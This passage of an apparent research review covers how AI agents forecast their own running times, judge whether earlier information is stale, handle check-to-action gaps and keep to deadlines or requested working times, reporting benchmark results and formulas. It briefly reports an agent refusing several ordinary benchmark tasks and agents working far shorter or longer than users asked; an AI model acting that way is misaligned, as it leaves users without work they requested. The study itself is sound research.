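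The models also estimated durations after finishing, when they could see their responses but no timestamps. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for responses that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for responses that took 19. OLMo's estimate of 30 seconds was close to the actual 27, but this was probably a coincidence, since its forecasts were unrelated to which tasks took longer.

In a final experiment, GPT-5 and GPT-4o each attempted six tasks with tools, such as building a web page and debugging a project. GPT-5 completed all six in 41 to 75 seconds each, but its forecasts were 6 to 26 times too long. GPT-4o completed only two. Four of its runs lasted about 610 seconds, which suggests a ten-minute limit. Its forecasts for those runs were within a factor of 2.5 of the actual time, but afterwards it estimated that each had taken about half a minute or less.

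Six tasks and 11 pairs are small samples, and all four models are now old. The experiments also provide little evidence about work that lasts for hours.

### Forecasts for longer work

In AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer agents on much longer tasks. For each task, an agent predicted in one session how many minutes it would need and did the task in another, where it was not told how long to take.

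| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical deviation | Average overestimate (geometric mean) | Log-log slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 | 1.3 times | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 | 1.4 times | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 | About 3 times | 0.89 |

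The slope β comes from fitting a line to the logarithms of the forecast *F* and the running time *T*:

log *F* = α + β log *T*

The slope β measures how sensitive the forecasts are to the length of the task. If β is 1, a task that takes 16 times as long gets a forecast 16 times as long. If β is 0.2, the forecast grows only 1.7-fold, and if β is 0, it doesn't grow at all. Neither a slope of 1 nor a high correlation shows that the forecasts are accurate, since they could all be too long. The average overestimate measures that bias.

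Bias accounts for much of Sol's error but little of Fable's. If the errors are roughly normal on a log scale, dividing every Sol forecast by 3 would cut its typical deviation from 3.8 to about 2.6. Dividing Fable's forecasts by 1.3 would leave its deviation at about 2.5, because its errors mostly scatter in both directions. Astra's typical deviation of 2.9 is far worse than the 1.2 it achieves when a user tells it how long to work.

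### Why an earlier study found almost flat forecasts

In a preliminary study on ProgramBench alone, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found slopes of only 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. Both models forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus took 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 took 17.5, so 64% of Opus's forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real time, compared with 1% of GPT-5.5's. Opus's advantage was mostly luck, because on its runs of under 25 minutes it overestimated by about as much as GPT-5.5 did on the same tasks.

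The narrower range of tasks is a likely reason for the flat slopes. GPT-5.5's runs lasted 5 to 38 minutes and Opus's 10 to 177, and every task involved the same kind of work. AgentTime mixes many kinds of task, so a forecaster can get a high slope just by knowing roughly how long each kind takes. Suppose answering a multiple-choice question takes about 1 minute and writing a program takes about 60. An agent that forecast 2 minutes for every question and 90 for every program would have a slope of about 0.93 overall, but zero within each kind.

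When tasks have similar running times, more of the variation in those times comes from unpredictable differences between runs, which lowers the slope. This is less likely to explain Opus's result, since its running times varied almost 18-fold.

The studies also used different models. In the preliminary study, the agent wrote its forecast on the first line of the same session in which it did the task, which could have affected how long it worked. Calculating AgentTime's slopes separately for each benchmark would show how much of the improvement comes from the wider range. In another preliminary experiment, giving agents documentation and a chance to explore the program did not consistently improve their forecasts, and it made Sol's forecasts longer.

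### Whether models repeat human durations

Because training text mostly describes how long work takes people, a model might give the human figure for its own work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this in 4,100 fresh sessions by asking how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. A small wording change, replacing "complete" with "finish", changed the estimates by only about 10%.

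The models don't just repeat human durations when forecasting their own work. Fable forecast that rebuilding LuaJIT, a program that runs code in the Lua language, would take it 8 hours and would take a person 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work. Both models gave slightly shorter times for themselves than for "a frontier AI agent".

The models may still start from a human duration and shorten it too little. On short tasks, neither model forecast that it would be faster than a person, but the advantage they expected grew to about tenfold on long ones. Shortening the human duration too little would help explain why GPT-5 forecast minutes for work that took seconds. In AgentTime's main experiment, Sol's forecasts for itself were about three times too long. If its estimates for people were three times longer than those forecasts, it would have had to divide them by about nine to predict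 its own running time correctly.

A better test would compare the forecasts with recorded human times for the same tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) asks Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate human completion times, using a prompt with reference points across the expected range of difficulty. An experimenter could use the same prompt to ask how long the model itself would take, then check whether the two estimates rise and fall together.

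People tend to make the opposite error and underestimate how long their own work will take. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would hand in their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. Yet predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77, so students who predicted longer times did tend to take longer.

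Buehler and colleagues found that people predicting how long a task will take focus on their plan for it and neglect how long similar tasks took them before. Their tendency to underestimate disappeared when they had to connect past experience with the prediction. People who predicted someone else's completion time overestimated it. A model is loosely similar to this second group, since it normally has no record of its past runs and must rely on what it has read about other people's work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) caution in *Time Predictions* that overoptimistic predictions need not come from an optimistic disposition. Likewise, an agent's high forecasts aren't evidence of pessimism.

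### Why token forecasts err the other way

Models tend to underestimate the tokens and other resources they will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs by five models in four settings: box-pushing puzzles, research questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. It then replayed each run to the model one turn at a time, with a summary of the resources used so far. At each turn, the model had to give a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible.

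In all 20 combinations of model and setting, estimates that missed were more often too low than too high. The best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse, gave a range that contained the true amount only about half the time. Bai and colleagues also found that all eight models they tested underestimated beforehand how many tokens they would use, and that the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39.

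These results don't contradict AgentTime, because neither study had agents predict wall-clock time. The warehouse task had a time budget, but it was in simulated weeks. An agent can underestimate its tokens and still overestimate its time if it also underestimates its speed. Suppose an agent expects to generate 10,000 tokens at 10 a second, which would take 1,000 seconds. If it actually generates 20,000 at 80 a second, it finishes in 250 seconds, a quarter of the time it predicted, despite generating twice as many tokens.

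Much of the token error in Bai and colleagues' study also involves input tokens. Because every call includes the whole context, a few unexpected calls can add hundreds of thousands of input tokens but relatively little time. A direct comparison would need forecasts of both tokens and time for the same runs. It might also show that models don't calculate durations from token counts.

### Choosing between a fast and a slow helper

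Forecast errors matter most when one agent assigns work to others. Suppose a coordinating agent needs an answer within 20 minutes and can choose between a quick helper that would take 3 minutes and a more thorough one that would take 10. If both overestimate threefold, they forecast 9 and 30 minutes, so the coordinator rejects the thorough helper even though it would have finished with 10 minutes to spare. The shared bias would not matter if the coordinator only needed to know which helper was faster.

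A coordinator will find it harder to compare helper models by their forecasts when their forecasts are biased by different amounts. In AgentTime, the median forecast was 15 minutes for both Fable and Sol, although Sol's median running time was less than half of Fable's. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.8's average forecast was 99 minutes, 1.4 times GPT-5.5's average of 72, but Opus 4.8 actually took almost five times as long as GPT-5.5.

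Even when forecasts are unbiased, random errors can make the slower of two helpers look faster. Suppose each helper's forecasts are typically off by a factor of 2.6, with independent errors that are normal on a log scale. If one helper takes twice as long as the other, the coordinator will misjudge which is faster about a third of the time. If it takes five times as long, the coordinator will be wrong about one time in six. These rates would be lower if both helpers misjudged the same tasks in the same direction.

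Forecasting also uses tokens. In Bai and colleagues' study, the agents could inspect the code before answering. For most models, the forecast took less than half as many tokens as the task, but two older Claude models used more than twice as many on the forecast as on the task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes a way to predict a new coding task's token use with little computation. A coordinator could use this method instead of asking the helper.

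Garikaparthi recommends logging how long each type of task has taken and using the log to predict running times. Telling a model about its errors may also help. GPT-5 overestimated five tasks by an average factor of 13.2. After learning how far off it had been on one task, it overestimated five new ones by an average factor of 2.3. Because the tasks were different, the feedback may not account for all of the improvement, and individual forecasts were still off by factors of 2 to 4.

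A coordinator can also start the thorough helper and reconsider partway, though the helper may be slow to report trouble. In runs that eventually failed, Lin and colleagues' models rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run as soon as the model rated success as impossible would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but it would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

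A log of past running times goes out of date when a provider changes the model's speed. If the harness records the number of generated tokens separately from tool delays, the coordinator can put the new speed into the formula for *T* and keep using the old records.

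## Judging whether earlier information is still current

A hotel price or train delay that an agent looked up earlier in a conversation can go out of date, just as running times can. When the user asks about it again, the agent can answer from the earlier result or make a new tool call. Cheng and colleagues call it over-reliance on earlier context when the agent gives the user outdated information, and under-reliance when it makes the user wait for a call that returns the same answer.

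### When a new check is worth its cost

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a fact changes at random moments, at an average rate λ. The chance that it has changed at least once in the time *t* since the agent observed it is

P(changed) = 1 − *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>

If *C* is the cost of checking and *E* is the cost of answering from an outdated fact, the agent should check when

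(1 − *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>) × *E* > *C*

Checking whether earlier information is still current becomes worthwhile once the time since it was last confirmed, *t*, exceeds −ln(1 − *C*/*E*)/λ, where *C* is the loss from making a check, *E* is the loss from relying on outdated information, and λ is the average rate at which the information changes. When *C* is 5% of *E*, this limit is about a twentieth of the average time between changes.

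| Average time between changes | Check again after, if a check costs 5% of an error | Check again after, if a check costs 40% of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 31 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 1 day | 74 minutes | 12 hours |
| 1 year | 19 days | 6 months |

A check can do harm even when the tool is fast, because it can interfere with the agent's work. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) measured the effect of a refresh, which queries the environment and shows the agent the result. Refreshing raised the success rate by 13.4 percentage points when the agent's observations were two steps out of date, but lowered it by 9.0 points when they were current. In the model's terms, *C* is 9.0 points. Checking an outdated fact gains *E* − *C*, which is 13.4 points here, so *E* is 22.4. A check would then do 40% as much harm as an error, as in the last column.

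That gain is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 22.4 points. When the experimenters made the query but hid its result from the agent, success with outdated observations still rose by 10.5 points, so much of the benefit did not depend on the new information.

The age *t* is the time since the observation, not since the message that last repeated it. Suppose an agent checks seat availability at 2:00 p.m., repeats the figure at 2:25 while answering another question, and receives a booking request at 2:26. If availability changes every ten minutes on average, there is a 93% chance that it has changed since the check. An agent that counted from 2:25 would put the chance at 10%. A harness that shows only the time since the previous message makes this mistake easy. If the tool returned a stored copy, *t* should be the time since the copy was made.

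Many facts do not change at a constant rate. In the video example, a forty-minute conversion is very unlikely to finish in its first minute and very likely to have finished within three hours. The agent therefore needs to track how long the job has been running as well as when it last checked.

Other information expires at a known moment. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models with items that a service issues for a limited time, such as download links and login tokens. An agent has to allow for the time it will spend on other work before using the item. A link issued at 2:00 p.m. and valid for 15 minutes still works at 2:08, but if the agent starts a ten-minute job then, the link will expire before the job finishes.

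The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8% of its attempts. Newer models were not always better; successive versions of GPT-5 scored 23%, 71%, 49% and 75%. The scores reflect copying accuracy as well as timing, because an agent also failed if it miscopied a link or token.

Something the user says can also show that an earlier fact is outdated. If a user mentions moving from Paris to Lyon, a note about their local gym is probably obsolete even if it is only a day old. *STALE* (2026) tests whether models notice when a later remark implies that an earlier memory no longer holds.

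Even an explicit correction can lead an agent to fail a task it would otherwise complete. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, gave 15 open models 24 tasks each, including travel bookings and office work. Each agent attempted each task once with the final details from the start and once with a correction partway through. In 52 of the 360 pairs of runs, the agent succeeded without the correction but failed with it, and in 20 it failed without the correction but succeeded with it. Chance probably explains some of these differences, since the agents ran each version only once.

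### How TicToc tests the decision

Cheng and colleagues' dataset, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios in which an agent has tools for looking things up and sometimes for making bookings or other changes. In the last message, the user might compare two earlier results, ask whether a booking still holds or repeat a request that failed. *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version of the dataset with 34 scenarios.

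The three versions of each of the 1,864 conversations differ in the gap before this message, which the researchers drew at random around these averages:

| How fast the facts change | Examples | Conversations | Small gap | Medium gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Baggage rules, degree requirements | 544 | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately | Weather forecasts, parcel tracking | 681 | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
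| Quickly | Share prices, live sports scores | 639 | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five students or paid online workers rated each version on a four-point scale from "answer directly" to "call the tool". The researchers rejected surveys in which someone repeatedly wanted a tool call after a short gap but not after a longer one. Of the 5,592 versions, they kept the 3,016 on which raters clearly agreed, so TicToc leaves out the cases where the choice was least clear.

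The paper's description of this step contradicts itself. On its scale, 0 means answering directly and 3 means calling the tool, but the 1,112 samples that averaged below 0.5 are described as the ones where people preferred a tool call. The two labels are probably swapped, which would mean people preferred a call in the other 1,904 samples. The 2025 version also had more samples where people preferred a call (1,147) than where they preferred a direct answer (232). A similar swap in the scoring would turn a true 35% into a reported 65%, but this is unlikely because the 2025 version selected its samples differently and produced similar scores.

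Written out, TicToc's balanced accuracy score is

score = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

TP is the number of samples where people wanted a tool call and the model attempted one, and FN is the number where they wanted a call but the model didn't attempt one. TN is the number of samples where people wanted a direct answer and the model made no call, and FP is the number where it called the tool anyway. A model that called the tool in 90% of the samples where people wanted a call, and in 80% of those where they wanted a direct answer, would score (90% + 20%)/2, or 55%. It would rarely over-rely on old results but would usually under-rely on them.

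Adding timestamps raised the 18 models' scores modestly, from roughly 50% to at most 65%. In the 2025 version, timestamps made every model call tools more often in both groups. They may therefore have made the models more likely to check regardless of how much time had passed.

Cheng and colleagues also tried writing the elapsed time beside each message, such as "2 minutes passed". Most models did no better than with timestamps alone, and the few that improved gained at most 4 percentage points. Subtracting timestamps was therefore not the main difficulty. To decide whether earlier information is still current, a model also has to judge how quickly that information changes.

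All 18 models also called tools more often in longer conversations, and scores fell in the longest ones. The average increase in tool calls across models remained when the researchers compared only samples with similar time gaps. The models may have been using length to estimate elapsed time. But neither comparison controlled for subject, so the longer conversations may also have covered different kinds of information.

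### Reasoning, instructions and training

In the one direct comparison of longer and shorter reasoning, Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning on and off, and it scored about the same either way.

Adding "Be aware of the time elapsed" to the system prompt had little or no effect. A longer prompt included examples, such as houseplant soil, which cannot dry out in five minutes but will in four days. The longer prompt substantially improved the scores of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but most other models gained little.

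Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In TicToc, one response in each pair calls the tool and the other answers directly. For a conversation *x*, a preferred response *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected response *y*<sub>l</sub>, the training minimizes

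loss = −ln σ(β[ln(π(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*)) − ln(π(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*))] − δ)

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a response, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability from the original model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model may move from the original. The margin δ is |*S* − 1.5|, where *S* is the average human rating from 0 to 3. The margin is largest when everyone agreed, so training pushes the two responses furthest apart in those cases.

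Cheng and colleagues trained five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26. The researchers report "massive alignment gains" for all five. The models had not seen the test scenarios, so they must have learned something more general than the right answer for each subject.

Trained models could still have learned a rule that is too simple. In TicToc, every small gap is at most six minutes and every large gap is at least an hour, whatever the subject. A model that checked again whenever the gap exceeded half an hour could therefore separate all the small gaps from the large ones without judging how fast anything changes. The medium gaps offer a better test. A trained model should check a three-minute-old share price but may not need to check three-day-old baggage rules, and a fixed cutoff would get both wrong.

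Other work suggests that models can learn to use information about time. *TIME* (2026) reports that training improved Qwen3 models of four sizes on a test of reasoning from time cues. Siavoshian and colleagues trained a model to use a time value that never appeared in its prompt.

### Human preference and correct decisions

TicToc measures whether a model agrees with people, not whether it is correct. The conversations are simulated, so there is no real price or booking to check an old answer against. The annotators also didn't have to wait for a slow call or live with the consequences of a wrong answer. A hospital that considers errors very harmful and checks almost effortless might want its agent to call the tool every time, but that agent would score only 50%.

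The annotators were also told that the displayed time ran from the last retrieval, when it actually ran from the previous message. If a user looks up two share prices in turn and then asks which is higher, the first price is older than the displayed time suggests. The difference matters most for the three-second gaps, because the timing of earlier messages is based on a typical typing speed of about 37 words a minute, at which even a 12-word question takes 19 seconds.

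Many of the tested models are also old now, and newer ones may do better. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tested more recent models in an environment where some commands stopped working partway through a task. Claude Sonnet 5 used outdated commands 2.33 times per task, about the same as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.38), while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 0.93 times. Some of these errors are hard to avoid, since an agent may not learn that a command has changed until the command fails. The test also did not involve elapsed time, so it is better evidence of how quickly models abandon old information than of how well they judge its age.

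### Noticing that a date has passed and acting on it

The appointment experiment by Su and colleagues requires an easier judgment than TicToc because the earlier information includes a date. Once that date has passed, the agent should stop helping the user prepare. The table compares the agent's answers in matched cases when it had only a clock tool and when the harness supplied more information.

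| Extra information | Treated the past event as upcoming, clock tool only | Treated it as upcoming, with the extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date in the user's message | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| A clock reading already in the context | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| Today's date, the event date and a statement that it had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

Poor date arithmetic did not cause the errors. The four models with visible reasoning each answered at least 69 of 70 direct questions about dates correctly. Of 346 answers they gave after the event, 342 included reasoning that the date had passed, yet 120 of the 346 still treated the event as upcoming. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified a health check on 6 May as over, then told the user to copy down the appointment details and try again tomorrow.

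The stored notes included a plan to rest "tonight" and resume preparing the next day. Su and colleagues suggest that the models interpreted these words relative to the day the user returned instead of the day of the original conversation. If so, a harness could help by replacing "tomorrow" with a date when it saves a note. Errors were more common after a longer absence, rising from 18 of 93 after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days when the context already included a clock reading.

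In 58 of 87 answers, V4-Flash treated the event as upcoming even though its reasoning included the fact that the date had passed. The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never made this mistake. Not all current models have the problem, then, though Su and colleagues tested only Chinese-language conversations.

The statement that the date had passed worked much better than the elapsed times in TicToc, probably because it gave the model a conclusion. Given only "two minutes passed," the model must infer whether a price is still reliable. A harness can easily compare two dates, but to make a similar statement about a price, it would need to estimate how often the price changes.

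### Changes between a check and an action

An agent can act on outdated information even when it has just checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied it in agents that operate web pages. In one test, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500, but the price rises to $700 while the model is producing its next action, and the agent clicks "buy" anyway.

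The researchers tested ten agents on three kinds of change: the page layout shifted, a value such as a price changed, or something like a one-time password expired. Every agent failed on at least one kind. Agents that selected buttons through the page's code often coped with layout changes, because the code still pointed to the right button. Agents that clicked on screen coordinates could hit an advertisement that had just appeared there. Selecting the right button doesn't help when the price beside it has changed, and no design prevented such failures.

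AI systems often have the opportunity to act on outdated information. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel and office settings and found that 56 involved reading something and later acting as if it had not changed. This causes an error only if the information changes in between, and most of the time it does not.

Under the recheck model, if a ticket price changes every ten minutes on average and the agent takes 20 seconds between reading the page and clicking, the price has about a 3.3% chance of changing in that time. The chance rises if the agent reasons for longer before clicking.

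Jiang and colleagues reduced the gap by having software monitor the page while the model works. Just before the click, the software checks for relevant changes and, if it finds any, cancels the action and alerts the user. This leaves a gap of around a tenth of a second, which in the same example lowers the chance of a change during the gap to about 0.02%. But a harmless change to the page can also stop a purchase.

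The gap disappears entirely only if the service checks the condition and carries out the action in one step. For example, a booking system could complete a purchase only if the price is still $600 or less. Some web services already handle edits to stored data in a similar way. The agent sends its edit with a label for the version it read, and the service rejects the edit if a newer version exists. Ordinary web pages have no standard way to do this.

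An agent may also be unsure whether its own action took effect. In part of AGIBenchmark, the first attempt at an operation such as a booking returned an unclear status. The operation had taken effect in half of the runs, and the agent could find out only by checking. Agents completed 70 of 180 tasks when the status was clear. When it was unclear, they completed 67 of 180 if the operation had gone through, but only 14 of 180 if it hadn't.

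Zhu and colleagues found that in 235 of the 310 runs where an agent received the unclear status, it neither successfully checked the result nor successfully retried. Checking first is safer, because retrying a booking that had already gone through could buy a second ticket.

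## Keeping to a deadline or a requested working time

An agent that checks every price twice may still fail to buy a ticket because the sale closes while it is checking. It has to control how long it takes as well as how old its information is.

Requests that mention the same amount of time can require different behaviour. "Finish this within an hour" sets a limit, and an agent that finishes in two minutes has met it. "We have an hour to reach a deal" also requires the agent to change its behaviour as the hour runs out, for example by accepting an offer it would have rejected earlier. "Work on this for an hour" requires the agent to keep working for the full hour (duration-following).

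The consequences of missing a time limit can be minor or serious. *Late but Valuable* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory, where a reaction or cell culture continues while the model works, so a late answer can ruin the sample and waste the materials and machine time spent on it.

### Negotiating against the clock

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) has two copies of a model negotiate a job contract to test how they adapt to an approaching limit. One plays a hiring manager and the other a candidate, and they have to agree on seven points, including salary, start date and holiday. Each has an outside offer to fall back on and a private table that gives a value to every option. The tables differ, so some trades benefit both sides.

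Each pair of agents has 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. Messages are timed as if spoken at 150 words a minute, so a typical 93-word message takes 37 seconds. In the basic condition, both agents are told only the total time, at the start. In the other, every message comes with the time remaining, such as "137 seconds left". The table shows how many of 100 negotiations ended in a deal when the model was GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time.

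| Time limit | Total time only | Remaining time shown each turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0 | 8 |
| 300 seconds | 1 | 33 |
| 360 seconds | 11 | 56 |

Overall, the agents closed 4% of deals with only the total time and 32% with the countdown. They made about equally good offers and used about the same number of words in both conditions. The main difference was in acceptance. For an offer of the same value under the same time limit, the odds of acceptance were 6.4 times as high with the countdown.

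The same model could reach a deal within a few messages. When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a number of seconds, it did so in 495 of 500 negotiations, and in the other five an agent chose its outside offer. Under the time limits, agents given only the total time exchanged 6.7 messages on average, more than the five that were enough under the tightest message limit.

A message limit is easier to follow because the agent can count the messages in its context. The agents under a time limit could have estimated the time used from the transcript and the speaking rate given in their prompts, although models count their own words badly. The average negotiation was 627 words long, or about 250 seconds of speaking time, which was most of the time available.

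Sehgal and colleagues then replaced the countdown with a reminder on every turn that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. These agents closed more deals than those with the countdown, even though the reminder was the same from the first turn to the last. Not knowing the exact number of seconds left was therefore not the main obstacle for this model. It also had to make concessions as time ran short, and the urgent wording prompted that more directly. However, a test that counts closed deals favours haste, and the same wording could hurt an agent that has plenty of time and would gain by holding out.

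In two further experiments, the researchers repeated the total time on every turn or told the agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time before acting. They ran new baselines for each experiment because the models' results had changed over the months. The percentages are the share of deals closed across all three limits.

| Model | Change to the prompt | Total time only | With the change | With the countdown |
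|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Total repeated | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Told to track time | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Total repeated | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Told to track time | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Total repeated | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to track time | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Repeating the total time helped two of the models a little, so forgetting the deadline explains only a small part of the failure. An instruction to track time helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than a real countdown did, which suggests that this model could adapt but didn't do so unprompted. The instruction also draws attention to the deadline, so the gain may not come from accurate estimates. It didn't help GPT-5-mini. When the researchers removed the simulated speaking time, that model closed 95% to 98% of deals with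 only the total time, but 21% to 60% when it had to track time. The extra reasoning may have used up the time.

Long reasoning clearly hurt some other models. Qwen3-8B closed 31% of deals with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it generated about 2,500 reasoning tokens per message, sent only two messages per negotiation, and closed no deals. The countdown had a statistically clear benefit in five of the ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals in any condition, so its results provide little evidence about how it handles time. All of these models date from 2025, and the study did not compare them with humans.

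### Fitting the reasoning to the time available

A model can save time by writing less. In their urgency experiment, Wang and colleagues gave six models 2,017 questions with and without a plea for a quick answer. The plea shortened answers by about 11% on common-sense questions, 8% on school mathematics and 5.5% on hard science questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. These savings are small, since a 10% cut turns a 20-second answer into an 18-second one.

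In the BombRush experiment, a model has 300 simulated seconds to find a hidden bomb in an 8-by-8 grid, moving one square at a time. Its reasoning uses up the time, and it sees the time remaining at every step. Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per step as the remaining time fell. They did not do this in a version without a time limit.

The time pressure was mild, however, because 300 seconds was enough for about 24 to 30 steps at each model's usual length of reasoning, and a run could last at most 20 steps. The four models ran out of time in at most 6% of runs. In a harder version, with a moving bomb and up to 30 steps, they ran out of time in 10% to 30% of runs.

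In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) set tighter limits. For mathematics and science questions, they measured how long a model took without a limit, then allowed it 0.75, 1, 2 or 3 times as long and counted late answers as wrong. The model could call a timer to check the elapsed time. For text games and machine-learning tasks, they set the budget as a multiple of the average time per step.

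They also trained Qwen3-8B to use such budgets. They first fine-tuned it on about a million examples in which a larger model solved problems with a timer, along with records of text games and data-science exercises. Then they used reinforcement learning. If *t* is the time taken and *T* the limit, the reward is

0 if *t* > *T*

*r*<sub>f</sub> if the answer is on time but wrong

*r*<sub>f</sub> + *r* + λ sin(π*t*/2*T*) if it is on time and right

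Here *r*<sub>f</sub> is a fixed reward for finishing in time and in the right format, *r* is the reward for accuracy, and λ sets the size of a bonus for using the time. Using half the time earns 71% of the bonus and using nine tenths earns 99%, so using the last tenth adds little and risks missing the deadline. During training, the researchers also scaled the reported generation time to imitate faster and slower hardware, which should make the model less likely to learn one fixed speed.

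The table shows the percentage of answers that arrived on time when the limit was three quarters of the usual time. AIME is a mathematics contest, MATH contains easier mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Fine-tuned on timed examples | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
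| Fine-tuned, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Fine-tuned, then time-based reinforcement learning | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3 | 43.4 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3 | 48.0 | 34.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the timed examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards accuracy without a time limit, undid much of it. Answers that arrived on time were also not always correct. On AIME, the share of answers on time rose by 23 percentage points after the full training, but accuracy rose by only 7, from 26.7% to 33.3%.

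Giving the models a timer did not solve the problem either. DeepSeek-V3.2 called it on every AIME question but was still late on two thirds of them. GPT-5.1 called it on only 8% of the questions in the other two sets.

The reward formula penalizes lateness but gives a higher reward to correct answers that take longer, so a model that already has the answer could gain by waiting. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the user set a time limit or asked the model to work for a certain period.

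### Working for as long as the user asked

In their duration-following experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work on each of AgentTime's 222 tasks "for a full" number of minutes or hours and to do the task as well as possible in that time. Each agent attempted each task in three separate sessions, with requested times typically a factor of four apart, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Across all tasks, the requested times ranged from one minute to 60 hours.

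All three agents could read a clock. Nobody told them to continue if they stopped early, and a hidden cutoff at twice the longest time requested for the task ended 41 runs. The researchers excluded seven runs in which Fable 5.1 refused the task within 30 seconds, which left 1,991. They counted a run as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical deviation | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times more |
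|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

The 5% rule is strict for short requests. If the requested time is 75 seconds, the run has to end between about 71 and 79 seconds, and a single step can take longer than that margin. This accounts for many of Astra's misses. Of its 226 late runs, 167 were on a task's shortest request, and its late runs typically took only 1.15 times the requested time. Sol was late on 91% of the shortest requests but on time for 64% of the longest.

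Fable missed by much more and in both directions. It ran too long on 79% of the shortest requests, typically taking 1.8 times as long as the user asked. It stopped early on 89% of the longest requests, typically after 30% of the requested time.

### A resemblance to Vierordt's law

Fable mostly works for as long as the task needs, whatever time is requested. On one task about negotiating a meeting, it worked for 8.7, 10.1 and 7.7 minutes when asked for 1, 4 and 20. Its errors resemble Vierordt's law, the pull towards the average when people reproduce a mixture of intervals, but the cause is simpler. An agent that always took nine minutes would be far too slow for the first request and far too fast for the last, even if it had a perfect sense of time. Each run also began in a new session, so Fable had no earlier requests to average.

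The exception was open-ended work, where an agent can always try to improve the result. On five such benchmarks, asking Fable to work 16 times longer made it work about 8.5 times longer, compared with about 1.6 times on the other 13. On one programming-contest problem, it worked longer with each longer request but always stopped well short: 3.6 minutes when asked for 10, 12 when asked for 40, and 61 when asked for 150.

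Newer Claude models respond to limits in a similar way. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave models 26 engineering tasks with no pass mark, such as designing an aircraft, and varied the time limit 128-fold. Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% of whatever limit it had, and Claude Opus 5.5 used 60% to 75%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol worked up to the limit.

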